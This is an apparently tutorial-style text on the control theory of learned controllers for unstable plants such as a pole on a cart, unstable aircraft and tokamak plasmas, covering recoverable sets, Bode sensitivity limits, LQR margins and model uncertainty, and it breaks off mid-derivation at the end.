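# Safe learned controllers for unstable systems with incomplete models

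## Unstable plants, feedback and what a model leaves out

A learned controller is a rule, often a neural network, that turns measurements of a machine or process into commands. It is learned from data or simulated practice more than derived from a designer's equations. Learned controllers fly racing drones and balance legged robots, and researchers have tried them on the magnetic fields of experimental fusion machines. Much of this work concerns unstable systems, which fall over, spin away or hit a wall without continuous correction.

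A bad controller on a stable system wastes energy or misses its target, and an operator can usually switch it off. That isn't a safe option when the system is unstable. Stein (2003) writes in *Respect the Unstable* that if an unstable aircraft's controller fails, the pilot ejects or dies. The equations behind a learned controller, or the simulator used to train it, never include everything the real machine does. They often leave out flexing parts, slow motors and design mistakes, some of which can make the machine fail.

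### The vocabulary

The *plant* is the physical system under control. Its *state*, x, is the list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines how it moves next. For a mechanical plant, these are usually positions and velocities. The *input*, u, is whatever the controller can set, such as a force or a voltage. A *policy* is the rule that picks the input, u = π(x). *Feedback* is the loop in which the controller measures the plant, chooses an input, lets the plant move, and measures again. Real sensors seldom measure the whole state, so a policy often has to work from partial and noisy measurements. An *equilibrium* is a state in which the plant would stay put if nothing disturbed it. A pencil balanced on its point is in equilibrium, but a small disturbance makes it fall.

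The *growth rate* λ puts a number on "not for long". Near an unstable equilibrium, with no control, a small error e grows as

e(t) = e(0) · exp(λt)

so it multiplies by 2.72 every 1/λ seconds and doubles every 0.69/λ seconds. If the plant has linear equations x' = Ax + Bu (the prime means rate of change), λ is the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the matrix A, which are the rates at which its separate patterns of motion grow or decay.

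A balanced pole of length l has growth rate √(g/l), where g is the acceleration of gravity. Shorter poles therefore fall faster, which is why Stein could balance a long stick in front of an audience but not a very short one.

A quadrotor, the common four-rotor drone, is a milder case. In the simplest rigid-body model, a small tilt stays constant, so its growth rate is zero. The drone still accelerates sideways while tilted, which can lead to a collision.

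The plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot ionised gas in magnetic fields, can be far more unstable. A vertically elongated plasma tends to run away up or down. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (Wai, Boyer and colleagues, 2026) lists sample growth rates of 5 to 20 per second for ITER, a large international tokamak, and 100 to 400 per second for DIII-D, a smaller American one. At 400 per second, an error doubles in under 2 milliseconds. The instability grows more slowly in large or thick-walled machines because the moving plasma induces currents in the wall that damp the motion.

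All of these plants are *under-actuated*. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) defines a mechanical plant as fully actuated in a given state if, for every acceleration, some input produces it, and as under-actuated otherwise. A cart-pole has one input but can move in two ways. A quadrotor flying in a vertical plane has two thrusts and three coordinates (sideways, up, tilt), so it must tilt before it can accelerate sideways. The term applies loosely to the tokamak, where the currents in the vessel wall have no power supply of their own and the control coils affect them only by induction. Input limits can also make a plant under-actuated. For example, a plant with x'' = u and |u| ≤ 1 cannot produce an acceleration of 2.

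An under-actuated system can still be controllable. Tedrake (2009), in *The Acrobot and Cart-Pole*, shows that near upright, and with no limit on the force, the cart's single input can bring the pole and cart back to rest in finite time. However, the designer cannot freely choose the path they take.

### A pole on a cart, with numbers

Take a pole of effective length l = 1 m, meaning that it falls like a point mass on a weightless 1 m rod. (A uniform stick 1.5 m long does the same.) The input is the cart's acceleration a, and the motor can deliver at most 3 m/s² in either direction. Let θ be the pole's angle from upright, in radians. Near upright,

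θ'' = (g/l)θ − a/l, with g = 9.81 m/s².

The first term is gravity pulling the pole further over, and the second is the cart moving the pole's base back underneath it. With a = 0 the growth rate is λ = √(g/l) = 3.13 per second, so an error doubles in 0.22 s. The masses of the cart and pole do not appear because the model takes acceleration as its input, which assumes a fast motor loop that supplies whatever force is needed.

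Two numbers describe the pole's motion, θ and θ', but only one combination of them is dangerous. Define

z = θ + θ'/λ.

Differentiating this and substituting for θ'' gives

z' = λ(z − a/g).

The companion quantity θ − θ'/λ obeys the same equation with −λ in place of λ, so it settles towards a/g on its own, but z moves away from a/g. The largest available a/g is 3/9.81 = 0.306. Once z passes 0.306 rad, z' is positive for every allowed input, and no policy, learned or otherwise, can save the pole. Below that value, full acceleration reduces z. Whether the pole can recover therefore depends only on z, which the angle alone does not determine. A pole leaning only 6° but tipping further at 0.8 rad/s has z = 0.36 and cannot recover. A pole at 20° that is swinging back at 0.5 rad/s has z = 0.19 and can.

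Roboticists use the same quantity for walking machines. In *Koopman DCM*, Caron (2026) calls it the divergent component of motion and notes that the convergent component needs no regulation because it tracks the input by itself. The formula is for a simplified pendulum, so Caron instead learned the coordinate from an hour of recordings from a two-wheeled biped, fitting a neural network so that its output grows the way z does. The fitted growth rate ranged from 3.3 to 4.2 per second depending on one training setting, and the resulting controllers tracked about equally well. On real hardware of this sort, one should expect to know λ to roughly this precision.

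*HULK* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots that push and carry loads, cautions that a robot may still be able to recover by stepping after its divergent component moves outside the area under its feet. The pendulum model only rules out coming to rest without a step. Whether a state is unrecoverable therefore depends on which inputs are considered.

The same single input must also control the cart, whose position p obeys p'' = a. The simple policy a = 2gz gives z' = −λz. From z = 0.1 rad, it brings the pole upright in a second or two but leaves the cart coasting at 0.63 m/s towards the end of its track. To brake, the cart must first speed up so that the pole leans backwards. Tedrake saw the same behaviour with a standard optimal linear controller, where the state often has to move sharply away from its target to reach it.

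### The nominal model and the residual

The equation for θ'' is a *nominal model*, the equations the designer starts from. The *residual* is the difference between what the plant does and what those equations predict. Over one time step of a digital controller,

x_next = f_nominal(x, u) + f_residual(x, u).

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) split a model this way in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* and treat the second term as the part to learn from data. With no prior knowledge, the nominal term is zero and the whole model has to be learned from data.

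Suppose the pole's true effective length is 1.1 m. At a lean of 0.1 rad, with the cart still and a time step of 20 ms, the nominal model predicts that θ' rises by 0.0196 rad/s, but it actually rises by 0.0178 rad/s. The residual of −0.0018 rad/s is smooth and proportional to the angle, so it is very easy to learn.

The linear equation leaves its own residual, because the exact equation is lθ'' = g sin θ − a cos θ. If the pole is released from rest at 0.30 rad under full acceleration, the linear equation gives θ'' = −0.06 rad/s², so the pole comes back, while the exact one gives +0.03 rad/s², so it falls. This difference of less than 0.1 rad/s² would hardly matter near upright, but here it reverses the outcome because the pole is at the limit of what the motor can recover.

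No function f_residual(x, u) can fully capture *unmodelled dynamics*, meaning behaviour with its own memory or time scale. If the pole bends, for example, its next state depends on how far it is bent now, which x does not include. The same x and u can then lead to different next states, and the differences look like noise in the data. Tedrake gives the example of a two-link robot arm with two motors, which is fully actuated in a model with rigid links and under-actuated in a model that lets the links flex. One remedy is to add recent history to the state, as Caron did by feeding the network the last ten samples of measurements and inputs, but this works only if the hidden part's memory is short enough to fit in the window.

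### Stability in formulas

Conclusions drawn from a model depend mostly on four definitions, all of which apply to the plant and its policy running together.

A *Lyapunov function* V is an energy-like quantity for which

V(x) > 0 away from the equilibrium, V = 0 at it, and V' < 0 along every trajectory.

The policy decreases V until the plant is back at its target. For the pole under a = 2gz, V = z² works for the unstable coordinate z, since V' = −2λz².

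The *region of attraction* of an equilibrium x̄ is

{ x(0) : x(t) → x̄ as t → ∞ },

the starting states from which this particular policy brings the plant home. A Lyapunov function gives a way to find part of it: Tedrake states the theorem that any bounded set {V ≤ ρ} on which V' < 0 lies inside the region. What a proof covers can be much smaller than the truth. The command 2gz reaches the motor's limit at z = 0.153, and an engineer who does the algebra only for commands within the limit certifies |z| ≤ 0.153. In the linear model the real region extends to 0.306, because even with the motor at its limit z keeps falling. The region always has an edge somewhere. Stein's argument for linear plants is general: if the input has a limit and the plant is unstable, there are starting states from which the plant diverges under any controller.

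An *invariant set* S is one for which

x(0) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0.

A set of states S is invariant under a policy if the plant, once inside S, never leaves. Schoellig and colleagues explain that safety needs invariance because meeting a constraint now does not guarantee meeting it later. For example, when the pole is at 6° and tipping fast, it satisfies "stay within 15°" at that moment, but no input will keep it within 15°. A policy is safe from every state in S if S is invariant under that policy and every state in S meets the constraints.

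*Input-to-state stability* deals with disturbances w, such as gusts and model error:

‖x(t) − x̄‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x̄‖, t) + γ(sup ‖w‖).

Here β fades to zero with time, and γ is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the largest one. The starting error dies out, and what remains is in known proportion to the disturbance. Say the cart's real acceleration differs from the command by up to 0.5 m/s². Under a = 2gz, as long as the command stays within the motor's limit,

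|z(t)| ≤ |z(0)| exp(−λt) + 0.5/9.81,

so z ends up within 0.051 rad, or about 3°. Schoellig and colleagues fold the model error into w, and that is how a residual enters a stability proof. There is a catch. A residual depends on the state, so a bound on it holds only where somebody has established it, and the argument is circular until one also shows that the plant stays in that region. Hence the need for invariant sets.

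### How much the designer knows about a failure

A *failure mode* is a distinct way the controlled plant can leave its safe states. How well the designer knows each one matters a great deal.

Some modes are *modelled*, meaning the nominal equations include them with numbers accurate enough to compute with. The pole falling and the cart hitting the end of its track are both modelled.

Others are *known in kind but not in size*. The designer can name the effect and perhaps put limits on it. Motor lag on the cart is one example, if the data sheet gives only a range. Stein describes another on the X-29, an unstable research aircraft. Its fuselage begins to bend at about 40 rad/s, and the frequency and damping of the bending change with fuel load and manoeuvres. The tokamak's version is harder to detect. *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (2026)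 points out that changes in the plasma's elongation, or in its distance from the wall, raise the growth rate without showing up in its measured position, so the plasma can become much harder to hold without appearing to move.

The rest are *unknown*. Nobody has written them down, so they have no equation or bound. Nobody can list the ones that affect a plant today, though there are many examples in hindsight. Stein's category is undiscovered design errors in hardware or software. The usual protection of running several identical computers and taking a vote doesn't work against these errors, because every copy fails in the same way at the same time. The X-29 therefore carried three digital channels, backed up by three analogue ones with very basic control laws.

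These describe what the designer knows, and that knowledge helps only if the design takes it into account. According to press reports that Stein cites, a prototype of the Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 because its control laws became unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed of movement, which is a common kind of limit.

### What kind of assurance

People use the word "safe" for claims with quite different backing. The strongest is a *proof over an uncertainty set*, which shows that for every plant in a stated collection and every start in a stated region, the plant stays safe or returns to its target. Tedrake gives the example x' = −x + αx³. With α = 1, the function V = ½x² proves that every start with |x| < 1 returns to zero. If α is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.5, the same function proves this only for |x| < 0.82. Covering more plants shrinks the region, and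 the proof guarantees nothing for a plant outside the collection.

A *probability statement* is weaker in form, for example that the pole stays within 15° throughout a run with probability 95%. Often the probability covers random noise and uncertainty about a fitted model, so it depends on every assumption that went into the fit. Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of functions chosen in advance and attaches error bars, is overconfident if the chosen functions are wrong. This would happen if, for example, functions for a rigid pole were used to fit one that bends. They list the guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error with no model of the plant, as "none intrinsic".

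A *record of tests* lists what someone tried and how often it failed. Jimenez Rodriguez (2026), in *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control*, reports a hopping robot that made over three thousand hops across stairs, ramps and narrow bridges. Tests on a real machine include everything the equations omit, which no proof can do. They are also the only one of these assurances that can reveal an unknown failure mode, though only if it occurs during testing. But consecutive hops by one robot are not independent trials, and they provide little evidence about ground unlike the ground it crossed.

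Jimenez Rodriguez trains networks by sampling states and penalising any that violate a Lyapunov condition. Stability is guaranteed if the condition holds at every state in the region. Checking the condition at a million sampled states without finding a violation is good evidence that it does, but a proof also requires an argument about the states between the samples.

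## Working out how hard the plant is to stabilise

The plant and its hardware set some limits on a controller that training can't change. An engineer can work them out in an afternoon from the growth rate, the input limit, the delay and the range of frequencies over which the hardware responds as expected. If the limits are too tight for the task, a stronger motor or a faster sensor will help more than more data.

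### Which states the motor can save

The pole's limit of 0.306 rad on z = θ + θ'/λ followed from the sign of z'. Solving the equation for z gives the same limit in a form that also covers delay. From z' = λ(z − a/g),

z(t) = exp(λt) · [ z(0) − λ ∫₀ᵗ exp(−λs) a(s)/g ds ].

The factor in front grows forever, so z stays bounded only if the bracket shrinks to zero:

z(0) = λ ∫₀^∞ exp(−λs) a(s)/g ds.

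The weights λ exp(−λs) add up to 1, which makes the right-hand side a weighted average of all the future values of a/g. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so the recoverable set is

|z| < a_max/g = 3/9.81 = 0.306 rad.

Half of the weight falls in the first 0.22 s, so late action has little effect. *Capturability-based Pattern Generation for Walking with Variable Height* (2018) gives a similar integral condition for a walking robot. It proves that an input brings the robot to rest if and only if it satisfies this condition, provided that the robot can produce the input and the input settles to the right final values.

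The linear model predicts that the motor can recover the pole from rest at a lean of up to 17.5°, or from a push that sets an upright pole turning at up to 0.96 rad/s. The exact equation gives 17.0° and 0.95 rad/s, so the linear estimates are close but slightly too high.

The pole's length doesn't affect the 17.5°. With a perfect motor, a 10 cm pole has the same limit as a 1 m pole. Length starts to matter once there is a delay. Suppose commands take 0.1 s to reach the wheels and the cart is idle when something pushes the pole. During that time z grows by a factor of exp(λ × 0.1) = exp(0.313) = 1.37, and it must still be under 0.306 at the end. The recoverable set shrinks to

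|z| < 0.306 / 1.37 = 0.224 rad,

or a standing lean of 12.8°. For the 10 cm pole, whose growth rate is 9.9 per second, the same delay leaves only 6.5°. If the cart is already carrying out earlier commands, the limit of 0.306 applies to the value of z predicted 0.1 s ahead. A good prediction stops the controller from sending the wrong command, but it doesn't win back the lost states.

The delay to use is the total time between an event and the force that responds to it, including the camera's exposure, the state estimate, the network's computing time and the motor. Tokamaks can tolerate very little delay. At the fastest sample growth rate for DIII-D, 400 per second, a delay of 1 ms shrinks the recoverable set by a third and a delay of 5 ms shrinks it by 86%.

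### How much error the loop must amplify

The recoverable set concerns large errors. Small ones have their own limit, because feedback that reduces errors at some frequencies amplifies them at others.

For a linear controller, let L(jω) be the response once round the loop, plant times controller, to a sine wave of frequency ω. The *sensitivity function* is

S = 1/(1 + L).

A disturbance of amplitude 1 on the measured output leaves an error of amplitude |S(jω)|. A value of 0.1 means that the loop removes 90% of the disturbance, and a value of 2 means that the loop doubles it. Hendrik Bode's integral fixes the total. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, a NASA analysis from 2025, states it for a single loop in which L falls off faster than 1/ω:

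∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π · (sum of the growth rates of the unstable motions in the loop).

Control engineers call these growth rates unstable poles, a term unrelated to the pole on the cart. The logarithm of the loop's sensitivity to disturbances, totalled over all frequencies, is zero if the open loop is stable, so improvement at some frequencies cancels deterioration at others. If the open loop is unstable, the total is positive. Stein compared this quantity to dirt, which a ditch digger can move around but never get rid of.

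In principle a designer could spread the dirt in a very thin layer over an endless range of high frequencies. Stein's objection is that even a thin layer needs a loop that behaves very precisely over all of those frequencies, and no hardware does. Beyond some frequency Ω, the *available bandwidth*, the designer can count only on the loop's response dying away, so |S| is close to 1 there. All of the positive area then has to fit below Ω. If M is the largest value of |S|, the area is at most Ω ln M, so Ω ln M ≥ πλ and

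M ≥ exp(πλ/Ω).

With λ = 3.13 per second, this floor is 1.64 if the cart's loop works up to 20 rad/s and 2.67 if it works only up to 10 rad/s. Every linear controller for the pole amplifies errors by at least this factor at some frequency. Stein estimates the limit for a human hand at 10 to 15 rad/s. At 12.5 rad/s, the floor is 2.2 for a 1 m pole and 4.2 for a 30 cm pole, which is roughly why people can't balance short sticks.

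The peak M also measures how close the loop is to instability, because L equals −1 at the edge of instability and its distance from −1, |1 + L|, is 1/|S|. Grauer converts M into stability margins. The *phase margin*, the extra lag that the loop can tolerate, is at least 2 arcsin(1/(2M)), and the loop gain can rise by at least a factor of M/(M − 1). A peak of 1.64 guarantees 36° of phase margin and a peak of 2.67 guarantees 22°. Military flight control specifications traditionally require 45° and a factor of 2 in gain.

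### Two unstable aircraft

Stein's main case was the X-29, a forward-swept-wing aircraft whose pitch instability has a growth rate of up to 6 per second. Flying it by hand would be like balancing a 1-foot stick. A useful loop must also reject slow disturbances, and doing so up to a frequency Ω₁ raises the lowest possible peak to exp[(πλ + Ω₁)/Ω]. With Ω₁ = 3 rad/s and an available bandwidth of 40 rad/s, Stein got a peak of about 1.75, and a loop of that shape had at most 35° of phase margin. The X-29 therefore could not meet the 45° requirement, and it flew under a relaxed specification. Several design teams had already argued for years about whose mistake caused the shortfall, but it came from the instability and the limited bandwidth. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. For the cart that means 31 rad/s, so both of the bandwidths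 above fall short.

Grauer repeated the analysis with six detailed linear models of the X-29. The integral held to every decimal place shown. Stein's figure of 40 rad/s for the available bandwidth also held up, but his reasons for it did not. The fuselage starts to bend at about 70 rad/s, not 40, and the flight computer was fast enough. The loop was limited by an actuator with a lag at 20 rad/s, for which the control law partly compensated. In one model the available bandwidth was about 25 rad/s with ideal sensors, 16 with the real sensor and filters, and 40 after a compensating network was added. Stein had called the available bandwidth a property of the hardware alone. Grauer's results indicate that it also depends on the controller, which makes it hard to know before a design exists.

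The X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft, has a worst growth rate of 3.1 per second, about half the X-29's, but its structure also starts to flex at about half the frequency, 33 rad/s. That leaves no room for the X-29's compensating network. Both aircraft use the same actuator, so one might guess from the hardware that the bandwidth is 25 rad/s. Grauer computed the peaks across 203 flight conditions, and they were mostly worse than this guess predicts. The X-59 also had trouble meeting the generic military margins, and its engineers worked out lower requirements for its mission, which it met.

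Grauer concludes that the calculation gives useful insight but is too imprecise for setting margins, which should be done with detailed linear models and randomised simulations. That seems right, but the floor still has a narrower use. If the floor computed from a generous Ω already breaks the specification, no tuning will meet it. The designer learns very little from a floor that satisfies the specification.

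### Whether the floor holds for a neural network

Bode's integral assumes a linear controller that doesn't change with time, and a neural network is neither linear nor, if it keeps learning, fixed. Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, used information theory to get a bound that needs much less. The plant must be linear, and the controller must keep it stable using only past and present measurements. Apart from that it can be anything, including a learned policy with randomness in it. For white Gaussian noise on the input, their result works out as

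RMS of the total input reaching the plant ≥ exp(λh) × RMS of the noise,

where h is the time between samples. This is Bode's floor again, with Ω equal to π/h, the highest frequency that the samples can represent. At 50 samples per second the factor is 1.06 for the pole, and at 10 per second it is 1.37. These are weaker than 1.64 because they account only for the sampling and not for a motor that stops responding well at 20 rad/s. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) takes the same route to a version of Bode's integral for nonlinear plants.

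The trade-off also appears in controllers built from data. *Feedback control of vortex shedding using data-driven modelling* (2026) fitted linear models with 8, 11, 15 or 18 patterns of motion to a vortex-shedding flow and designed a controller from each. The larger models captured faster instabilities, but the controllers designed to suppress those instabilities amplified disturbances over a broad range of other frequencies and became increasingly unstable.

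The peak of S is also useful for comparing learned controllers. Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026) used margins of this kind in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* and found that model-free reinforcement learning does badly when fast dynamics are missing from its state.

### What the sensor can see

Even with perfect actuators, a controller can fail because of where its sensor points. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) simulates a 1 m pole on a cart in front of a camera, with the top of the pole hidden. The camera sees one *fixation point* at height ℓ₀, and the controller receives only that point's horizontal position.

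The lower the point, the harder it is to tell a moving cart from a tipping pole. Near upright, the transfer from command to measurement has a zero at the rate q = √(g/(ℓ − ℓ₀)), meaning that an input growing at this rate can leave the measurement unchanged. Sensor noise passes into the motion through T = 1 − S, whose peak for a light pole must satisfy

peak of |T| ≥ (q + λ)/(q − λ).

As ℓ₀ falls, q approaches λ and the bound grows to infinity. Xu and colleagues point out that when the pole is near upright, the bound applies to every controller, linear or not. They then trained a reinforcement learning policy that took the last 200 measurements as input. They compared it with an H∞ controller, a robust linear design that limits worst-case amplification, which they built from a fitted model. The success rates below are the share of 10-second runs in which the pole stayed up.

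| Height of the visible point | Least peak of T (light pole) | RL, exact position | RL, depth camera | RL, colour camera | H∞, exact position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 76% |
| 0.9 m | 1.9 | 100% | 99% | 1% | 57% |
| 0.8 m | 2.6 | 100% | 69% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.7 m | 3.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The colour camera's position error was only 0.25% of the range, but this was enough to ruin the policy once the bound reached 1.9. The bound doesn't explain the 0% in the last row, because exact measurements have no noise to amplify and a linear controller that balances the pole from 0.7 m exists in theory. Xu and colleagues suspect that in hard versions of the task only nearly optimal policies earn a useful reward, so training gets little feedback. If they are right, a plant close to its limits is also harder to learn to control.

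### Linear-quadratic control and its margins

The usual rival to a learned policy is the *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR. The designer linearises the plant to x' = Ax + Bu, chooses weights Q and R for errors and effort, and minimises

∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt.

The best policy is u = −Kx with K = R⁻¹BᵀP, where P solves the Riccati equation AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0. When only the input is penalised, the Riccati equation gives the policy a = 2gz for the pole's z.

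LQR is popular partly because of its safety margins. According to Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design*, the loop stays stable at any gain above half the design value, or with a phase lag of up to 60°. The gain margin is easy to check on the pole. If the motor delivers k times the command, then z' = λ(1 − 2k)z, which is stable for every k above one half.

These margins look too good for an unstable plant, and they depend on a motor that follows commands at any speed. Under a = 2gz, S is (jω − λ)/(jω + λ), whose size is 1 at every frequency, so the loop amplifies no disturbances. Bode's integral in its usual form would rule this out, but it doesn't apply here because L falls off only as 1/ω. With the 0.1 s delay from earlier, the phase margin drops from 60° to 29° and the peak of S rises from 1 to 2.3. At a delay of 0.19 s the loop goes unstable. Sampling also reduces the margins.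 Postlethwaite (2000) noted in an email on the question that a sampled controller approaches the textbook margins only as its sampling rate rises.

LQR also assumes that the controller knows the whole state. Usually it has to estimate some of it, and the standard method is a Kalman filter, which combines a model's predictions with noisy measurements. Adding one removes LQR's guaranteed margins. *At least it's an ethos?*, a lecture post on optimal control, calls the margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" for this reason and cites a counterexample by John Doyle. Doyle's plant has two states and one measurement. With the error weight and the assumed noise level both set to 60, the loop becomes unstable if the motor is just over 1% stronger or just over 8% weaker than the model predicts. The margins shrink as the designer asks for faster control. Some estimators are less fragile, but each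 design needs its own check, including one that uses a neural network to work out velocities from a history of measurements.

### Saturation, large angles and contact

Even with the full state, a linear policy works only locally once the input limit clips its commands. *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation* (2025) proves convergence for such a policy only from a bounded set of starting states. If the policy only has to control z, clipping a = 2gz does not reduce the range of z from which it can recover the pole. It can fail within that range when it must also bring the cart back to the centre. Suppose z is 0.25 rad and the terms that centre the cart contribute −2.8 m/s². The command is then 4.9 − 2.8 = 2.1 m/s², less than the 2.45 m/s² needed to stop z from growing. The motor could easily deliver 2.45 m/s², but the pole falls because the policy adds the two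 goals together instead of putting the pole first.

The linearised equations are wrong at large angles. *Reachability Guarantees for Cart-Pole Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) uses a separate policy there, which pumps energy into a hanging pole until it swings up near the top. LQR takes over inside an ellipsoid {xᵀPx ≤ c} that the paper certifies for the full nonlinear equations. So a pole that has passed 0.306 rad may still be recoverable if it can swing all the way round without hitting anything, but a rocket balancing on its exhaust can't recover this way.

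Contact changes the recoverable set itself, since a walking robot can also save itself by stepping. *Dynamic Walking* (2020) describes the *capture point* as the place where the robot must step to come to a complete rest. *Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments* (2026) extends this to several steps by working backwards: a foothold is good for N steps if it leads to a state from which N − 1 steps are enough. Let b be the distance from the foot to the capture point, T the time before the next foot can land and R the longest step. While the robot waits, b grows by exp(λT), and then the step takes off up to R. With feet that are just points, the largest b from which N steps suffice is

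b_N = (b_{N−1} + R) · exp(−λT), with b₀ = 0.

For a mass 1 m above the ground, with steps of 0.5 m every 0.4 s, one step can recover from an offset of up to 14 cm from the foothold, two can recover from 18 cm, and no number of steps can recover from more than 20 cm. A design linearised about one foothold does not account for recovery by stepping.

### What a learned controller can add

A nonlinear policy can recover states in the recoverable set that LQR loses. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), a learned controller for a cart-pole with friction kept a larger set of states invariant than LQR, but used about 25% more control effort from the same starts (3.04 against 2.43). *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) compared certified regions for a neural controller and a clipped LQR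 on a planar quadrotor.

How often a policy stabilises the plant can depend heavily on the model it trained on. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested policies from 80,979 starting states on a detailed model of a laboratory cart-pendulum with a short track. A policy trained on the linear model stabilised the pendulum from 20% of the starting states, and one trained on the detailed model did so from 57%. Even a perfect policy wouldn't reach 100%, so it would help to know the highest percentage any controller could achieve.

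A learned controller may have no advantage over a linear one when the plant is nearly linear. *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports that an LQR re-linearised at every instant controlled a pendulum better than the neural controller did, and attributes this to the small linearisation error. Xu and colleagues' H∞ controllers performed worse than reinforcement learning, mainly because they failed outside a narrow range of starting angles, at most about 9°. But they needed only a few hundred data points, and Xu and colleagues expect that switching between several linear models would close the gap with a fraction of the data that reinforcement learning needs.

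No training method can produce a controller that stabilises the plant from outside the set. If a simulated policy balances the pole from z = 0.35 rad without letting it swing round, the simulator probably allows the motor to exceed 3 m/s², and the same policy will drop the real pole.

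## Stating what the model does not capture

The pole can recover from a standing lean of 17.5° only if the cart, motor and floor obey the nominal equations exactly. The designer defines an uncertainty set to find out how much of that range remains on the real machine. The set consists of the nominal equations and a list of possible departures from them, each with a form and a maximum size.

### Six kinds of omission

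The sizes in the last column are illustrative, for a small laboratory cart.

| What the model leaves out | Mathematical form | Entry for the cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameters | x' = f(x, u, p), with p in a known range | length l between 0.9 and 1.1 m |
| Matched force | x' = f(x) + B(u + d) | the cart's acceleration differs from a by up to 0.5 m/s² |
| Unmatched force | x' = f(x) + Bu + w, where no input cancels w | wind on the pole: lθ'' = gθ − a + w, with w up to 0.3 m/s² |
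| Neglected fast dynamics | T·a' = command − a | motor lag T up to 0.15 s |
| Mode switch | x' = f₁(x, u) or f₂(x, u), depending on which side of a boundary x and u are | the wheels slip above μg, with grip μ at least 0.35 |
| Hidden memory | x' = f(x, u, h) and h' = q(h, x, u), with h unmeasured | a warm motor delivers less than 3 m/s², but at least 2.5 |

Wrong parameter values are often the least harmful kind of model error. For example, under the policy a = k₁θ + k₂θ', a pole of length l near upright obeys lθ'' + k₂θ' + (k₁ − g)θ = 0, which is stable for every length as long as k₁ exceeds g and k₂ is positive.

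A *matched* force, such as wheel friction, acts through the same channel as the input, so a controller that knew d could subtract it. Wind on the pole is *unmatched*. Accelerating the cart at a = w would cancel the wind's effect on the pole, but the cart would keep accelerating for as long as the wind blew. The controller has to lean the pole into the wind instead, by w/g = 0.031 rad (1.8°). Under-actuated plants are prone to unmatched forces, and much of the theory leaves them out. *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (2025), for example, gives an adaptive controller strong guarantees for matched omissions only, and leaves open which other nonlinear systems could have such guarantees.

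Mode switches are hard to learn from data because data from one side of the boundary gives no sign of the switch. On a dry floor with a grip of 0.35, the wheels hold at accelerations up to 3.4 m/s², more than the motor can deliver, so a model without slip is exact. On a wet floor with a grip of 0.2, they slip at 2.0 m/s², and the largest recoverable z drops from 0.306 to 0.2 rad. Data from the dry floor would not show this, however much was collected.

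One way to bound the effect of hidden memory is to let the error depend on the recent past. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) writes the omitted term η as

|η| ≤ δ(1 + ‖Y‖ + ‖U‖),

where Y and U collect outputs and inputs and δ is a single number for the size of the omission.

Once the list exists, the designer can calculate what it costs. Suppose the pole starts to fall while the motor is warm and idle, and friction and wind both push the wrong way. The motor's acceleration builds up gradually, and the weighted average from the previous section turns this into a factor 1/(1 + λT). For the shortest pole, with λ = 3.30 per second, the largest standing lean that any controller can save is

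(2.5/1.495 − 0.5 − 0.3)/9.81 = 0.089 rad,

or 5.1°. A motor without lag would raise it to 9.9°, so a faster motor is the first thing to buy. A learned residual model can shrink some of the entries, but it does nothing for the lag itself.

### What follows from the size of the error alone

The designer often doesn't know the form of the missing part of the model. Shaking the cart at different frequencies shows only how far the measured response is from the predicted one. The designer can then model the motor as delivering (1 + Δ) times the command, where Δ is an unknown stable system whose size at frequency ω is at most W(ω).

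The *small-gain theorem* says what such a bound is worth. The *gain* of a system is the largest ratio of the size (root-mean-square, say) of its output to that of its input. Take two stable systems in a loop, with gains γ₁ and γ₂, and let v be a signal entering the loop from outside. The signal e going round the loop satisfies

‖e‖ ≤ ‖v‖ + γ₁γ₂‖e‖, so ‖e‖ ≤ ‖v‖/(1 − γ₁γ₂) if γ₁γ₂ < 1.

If the product of the gains is below 1, the loop is therefore stable. For an error at the motor, the other system in the loop is 1 − S, with S the sensitivity function, and the condition becomes

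W(ω) · |1 − S(jω)| < 1 at every frequency.

For the 1 m pole with k₁ = 20 and k₂ = 6, 1 − S is (6s + 20)/(s² + 6s + 10.19). Its magnitude is largest at zero frequency, where it is 1.96, so the loop tolerates any error of up to 51% of the command. The error can be nonlinear, time-varying, or unknown in form. At 10 rad/s, where |1 − S| is only 0.59, the loop tolerates an error of 170%.

The guarantee is conservative because it does not depend on the error's sign. A motor that delivers 51% too little is at the true limit because it can only just hold the pole, but one that delivers 51% too much is far from any limit. In the lag-free equations, any stronger motor works.

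An unstable plant also limits how much model error any controller can tolerate. A model error of up to 100% at all frequencies allows for a motor that doesn't respond at all. The pole would then fall, whereas a stable plant would remain stable.

The theorem also applies to learned models, with the network's error as Δ, but a more accurate network doesn't necessarily make the loop safer. As *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* points out, a deeper or wider network may reduce δ but also react more sharply to small changes in its inputs, which can lower the largest δ for which the stability proof holds. Nobody has yet worked out this trade-off in detail.

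### The motor lag

For the pole, the lag can be solved exactly. With a = k₁θ + k₂θ' passing through a motor of lag T, and l = 1 m, the motion follows the roots of

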